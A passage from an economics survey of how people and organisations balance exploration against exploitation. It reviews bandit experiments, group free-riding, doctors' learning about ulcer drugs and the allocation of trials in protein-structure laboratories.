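Hudja and Woods first offered an explanation in a 2020 working paper, which Woods summarizes in *List of Experimental Economics Papers*. They estimated a model that allowed for risk aversion, errors in combining the prior with the evidence, and misweighted probabilities. They found support for all three, but risk aversion appeared to be the reason subjects explored too little.

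The running example shows why risk aversion was the natural candidate. Suppose the director values each year's payoff at its square root, so a payoff of 3 is worth only 1.73 times as much to her as a payoff of 1. Her cutoff rises from 0.14 to 0.31, and she leaves after 3.9 years instead of nine.

The other errors do not have this effect by themselves:

- If she updates too conservatively, so that each silent year lowers the odds by only half the correct proportion, she stays for 17.9 years.
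- If she neglects the prior, and uses the square root of the prior odds in place of the odds, she leaves after 6.8 years at a prior of 0.3 and after 11.1 at a prior of 0.7. The gap between the two is half what it should be, which fits the weak reaction to the prior, but the average of the two times is unchanged.
- If she gives small probabilities too much weight, she overrates the remaining chance that a silent idea is right, and again stays too long.

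Both economists included the experiment in their dissertations. Hudja wrote in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* that risk aversion appears to contribute to the early stopping. Woods reported in *Essays on Experimental Economics* that the model with all the biases explains the findings well.

In the published paper, Hudja and Woods reverse their earlier conclusion. They now conclude that neither risk aversion nor the random ending drives the early stopping, and that the results are consistent with incorrect beliefs about exploration. The change is a reason for caution about this method, because a model with several free parameters can fit early stopping well by treating people as risk-averse, even if they stop early for another reason.

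Other experiments also provide evidence against risk aversion as an explanation. Hoelzemann and Klein measured their subjects' risk attitudes and could not establish that these affected behavior. In another chapter of the dissertation, Hudja had groups and single decision makers try out a reform that they could later abandon. Both abandoned it sooner than predicted, and additional treatments made it unlikely that risk aversion or incorrect updating was the reason.

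If incorrect updating is not the reason in that experiment, "incorrect beliefs about exploration" must mean something else there. A person can update correctly and still misjudge what she would gain by continuing. For example, she may overlook that after a success she could keep using the risky option for the rest of the game. No one has yet shown that subjects make this particular mistake, and the published finding is only that the data are compatible with mistaken beliefs.

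One older result suggests that people do not undervalue information itself. Hoelzemann and Klein report that Anderson's subjects explored less than they should have, yet would pay more for perfect information than it was worth. Anderson attributed this to a dislike of ambiguity. The result is hard to interpret because the payoffs came from a different distribution than the instructions implied.

### Groups that can learn from one another

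The other half of Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects played the same games, with the same random draws, but the risky option was either good for everyone in a group or bad for everyone. Subjects saw one another's choices and payoffs, so they could free-ride on others' experimentation.

| | Pairs, linked | Pairs, independent | Threes, linked | Threes, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky option, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
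| The same, at beliefs where free-riding pays | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one person exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Choices that follow a cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Average payoff per game | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The first row is weak evidence of free-riding, because members of a linked group learn faster and should give up sooner anyway. The second row compares people with the same beliefs, and the linked groups still explored much less. They also earned more, so they used what they learned from others, although for pairs the difference in earnings could more easily be due to chance.

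In these groups, one person often explored while the others waited, and people switched back and forth. This is closer to the turn-taking that Cripps and colleagues described than to the best equilibrium of Hörner and colleagues, in which players explore together and stop together. Taking turns lowered expected earnings by only 10 to 15 Australian cents a game compared with that equilibrium.

Strategy may not explain the whole difference. Linked groups also explored less at high beliefs, where nobody gains by waiting. At those beliefs, pairs used the risky option 68 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the control treatment. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that subjects meant to hold back at the beliefs where free-riding pays but did so at the wrong ones. The gap between treatments was significantly larger at the beliefs where free-riding pays for pairs, but not for groups of three.

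People may also learn too little from others. Hudja ran an innovation contest in which subjects knew how many attempts everyone had made. Their behavior was consistent with giving their own failures more weight than their competitors' failures, although both were equally informative.

### Several unknown options

With one risky option, people only have to decide when to stop. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, studied what people do when every option is uncertain. Each subject drew tickets from two or three boxes on a screen. Each box held 1,000 tickets, and subjects knew that every number of red tickets from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely. A red ticket paid 50 cents and a blue one paid nothing. Some subjects had exactly 25 draws per game, while for others each draw had a 4 percent chance of being the last. The 215 subjects, all American college students, each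 played 30 games.

Subjects chose a box with a lower expected payoff more often than the best policy requires, and found the best box less often. They also explored the wrong boxes. Suppose a subject has drawn five red tickets in ten from the left box and one in two from the right. Both boxes have the same expected payoff, but she should draw from the right one because she knows less about it. In situations like this, subjects chose the less familiar box less than 20 percent of the time when it was not the one they had just used.

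Hudja and Woods then fitted 14 strategies from earlier research to each subject's choices, with a penalty for strategies that have more adjustable parameters. Very few subjects came closest to the optimal policy. Most fitted one of two simple rules:

- *Win-stay, lose-shift with chance:* the probability of switching depends only on whether the last ticket paid.
- *Reinforcement learning:* each box has a score that rises when it pays, and the subject tends to choose the box with the higher score. She needs neither a prior nor Bayes' rule.

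Neither rule quite matched how subjects behaved. They became less likely to switch after the same result as a game went on, and they favored the box they had just used regardless of its record. Hudja and Woods therefore added inertia to reinforcement learning and to a rule that compares expected payoffs. Both versions penalize any box the subject is not currently using, and the subject chooses at random, with a higher chance of picking the box that looks better.

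Suppose the penalty is large enough that she stays 80 percent of the time when the boxes look equally good. If her current box looks better by the amount of the penalty, she stays 94 percent of the time. If the other box looks better by that amount, she is equally likely to stay or switch. She therefore explores most when the boxes look similar, which is when a mistake does the least harm.

Rules with inertia were the best fit for 164 of the 215 subjects. Hudja and Woods had designed these rules after seeing the subjects' choices, so they tested the rules again on 59 new people in shorter games. The rules were the best fit for 43 of them. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* proposes a different kind of random rule, which generalizes Thompson sampling with a parameter for how quickly exploration shrinks as information accumulates.

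Inertia and randomness can both help a subject gather information, though neither looks like a way to do so. Randomness sometimes leads her to try a neglected box, and inertia keeps her on a disappointing one long enough to learn more about it. In simulations of the fitted rules, weakening either one alone lowered average payoffs. People can thus get some of the benefit of exploring without calculating the value of information.

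Hudja and Woods raise a puzzle in their survey. People explore too little when there is one risky option and too much when there are several. A difference in measurement may help explain this. Experimenters measure exploration by how long a subject persists when there is one risky option, but by how often she picks an option with a lower expected payoff when there are several. The second measure counts any random mistake as exploration, so a person who undervalues information could still appear to explore too much.

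### Doctors and ulcer drugs

Real decisions have higher stakes than those in experiments, but economists have to infer what people knew and wanted. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, studied 34,972 patients in Rome who took anti-ulcer drugs between 1990 and 1992. These drugs suit some patients better than others, so a doctor may have to try several.

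Crawford and Shum assume that each drug has two unknown effects on a given patient, one on her symptoms and the other on her chance of recovery. The doctor starts with a diagnosis and a prior, updates by Bayes' rule after each prescription, and chooses drugs with the patient's future in mind. News is gradual rather than conclusive, and the problem ends when the patient recovers. Crawford and Shum use the sequence of prescriptions to estimate how much drugs' effects vary between patients, how fast doctors and patients learn, and how risk-averse they are.

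They find that a single prescription removes over two thirds of a patient's initial uncertainty. In their simulations, patients who learn and experiment do almost as well as they would if they knew each drug's effects from the start.

Patients took 1.2 different drugs on average, and 54 percent received only one prescription. Patients on the leading drug got it again at their next prescription in 94 percent of cases. Among patients with eight prescriptions, 10 percent changed drugs at the second, 3 percent at the fourth and 10 percent at the seventh. Crawford and Shum read the early changes as a sign of experimentation and the late ones as a sign of learning, but call this evidence "merely suggestive".

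A simpler rule could produce much the same pattern. A doctor who always prescribes whatever looks best now would also change drugs most often near the start if the first results change her opinion most. Repeated prescriptions are just as ambiguous, since they could reflect a good match, a risk-averse patient or habit. Following individual patients over time helps separate these causes, but only with a model of how people learn and choose. Crawford and Shum's model assumes that doctors look ahead.

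Economists later found that a forward-looking model fits physicians' choices about omeprazole, then a new ulcer drug, better than a myopic one. Doctors can learn from a prescription how good a drug is on average as well as how well it suits one patient. Evidence about one statin also appears to change their opinions of other statins, so the assumption that projects are independent seems to fail in the statin market.

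### Protein laboratories

The laboratories in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) come closer to the director's situation. They took part in the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion US National Institutes of Health (NIH) program that ran from 2000 to 2015. They worked to find the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each protein was a project, and the laboratories recorded nearly a million trials on more than 300,000 proteins. About 98 percent of trials failed. If a trial failed at the last step, the laboratory had to start again from the beginning, and only the first success on a protein had any value.

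Zhuo wanted to infer which rule the four largest laboratories used to allocate trials. The rule cannot be inferred from their choices alone, because a laboratory that keeps running trials that seem unlikely to succeed may be exploring, may have other goals, or may be bad at predicting success. Zhuo therefore used outside information about the laboratories' predictions and goals. The laboratories had published the machine-learning methods they used to predict success, so Zhuo rebuilt these and, for each day, trained them only on earlier trials. Zhuo took the laboratories' goals from the criteria the NIH used to judge them, then estimated the weight of each goal together with the parameters of the decision rule.

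The same rule, out of ten candidates, fitted every laboratory best. It ranks proteins by expected reward, adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of earlier trials, as in UCB1, and subtracts a penalty for the time since the last trial. When estimated on an early part of the record, the rule assigned an average probability of 73 to 87 percent to trials that the laboratories later ran, and less than 1 percent to trials that they did not run. It did much better than both a greedy rule, which always picks the highest expected reward, and an approximate Gittins index.

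This is good evidence that the laboratories favored proteins they had tried less often and more recently, but weaker evidence that they valued information. If proteins were unrelated and practice did not help, exploration would have no value here. A failure would only lower a protein's prospects, and a success would leave nothing more to gain from it, so the best trial would always be the one with the highest expected reward now. The case for exploring rests on what a laboratory learns from a trial about similar proteins. But the bonus in the winning rule depends on how often the laboratory has tried the same protein, not on how much it knows about similar ones.

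Anything else that led managers to spread their trials widely would raise the estimated bonus too. The comparison with simpler rules is uneven because Zhuo's greedy rule and Gittins index have no term for the time since the last trial, and part of the winning rule's advantage may come from that term instead of the bonus. Zhuo also left out the first five years, when the laboratories often described their decisions as "ad hoc" in their own records, so the fit covers only the period after they had adopted a more systematic approach.

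Zhuo also simulated what other rules would have achieved. One laboratory could have increased its total reward by up to 28 percent by trying each new protein once and then always choosing the one with the highest expected reward. Others already seemed to use the best of the practical rules Zhuo tried. Knowing every protein's true chance of success would have nearly doubled rewards, so better predictions could have helped more than a better rule for exploring.

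### What experimenters tell their subjects

In laboratory experiments on the standard model, subjects know the prior, the payoffs and how a good option produces them. Hoelzemann and Klein also told each group whether its members' risky options were linked. Hudja and Woods recommend giving subjects a full prior, because otherwise subjects form their own, and an experimenter who doesn't know it can't work out how long they should explore.

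This makes the experiments good tests of how people decide when the model's assumptions are true, but they can't test those assumptions. Even if every subject had stopped at exactly the right second, we would not know whether drugs or research ideas produce news at a constant rate, or whether people outside the laboratory know that rate.

Subjects' mistakes are just as hard to generalize to other settings. Inertia is an error when switching boxes is free, but not when switching requires a firm to retrain its staff. Switching after one bad result is sensible if options can deteriorate. A subject who distrusts the stated prior of 0.5 and prepares for one as low as 0.3 will give up early, for the same reason as the cautious decision makers in Auster and colleagues' paper. Her caution may be a habit that serves her well elsewhere.

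Decision makers in field studies get no information from the economist, who has to make assumptions about what they believe and how they learn. Crawford and Shum specify how doctors learn, and Zhuo reconstructs what laboratories believed. Neither study tests whether decisive news arrives at a constant rate, and records of waiting times are too incomplete to answer that question on their own.

An experimenter could narrow the gap by hiding the rate and showing subjects the histories of past projects. Some subjects would see histories in which good projects produced news at a constant rate, and others would see histories in which good projects produced news only after two hidden steps. With the payoffs of the running example and a prior of 0.18, subjects who understood the histories should try the risky project in the first group but not in the second.
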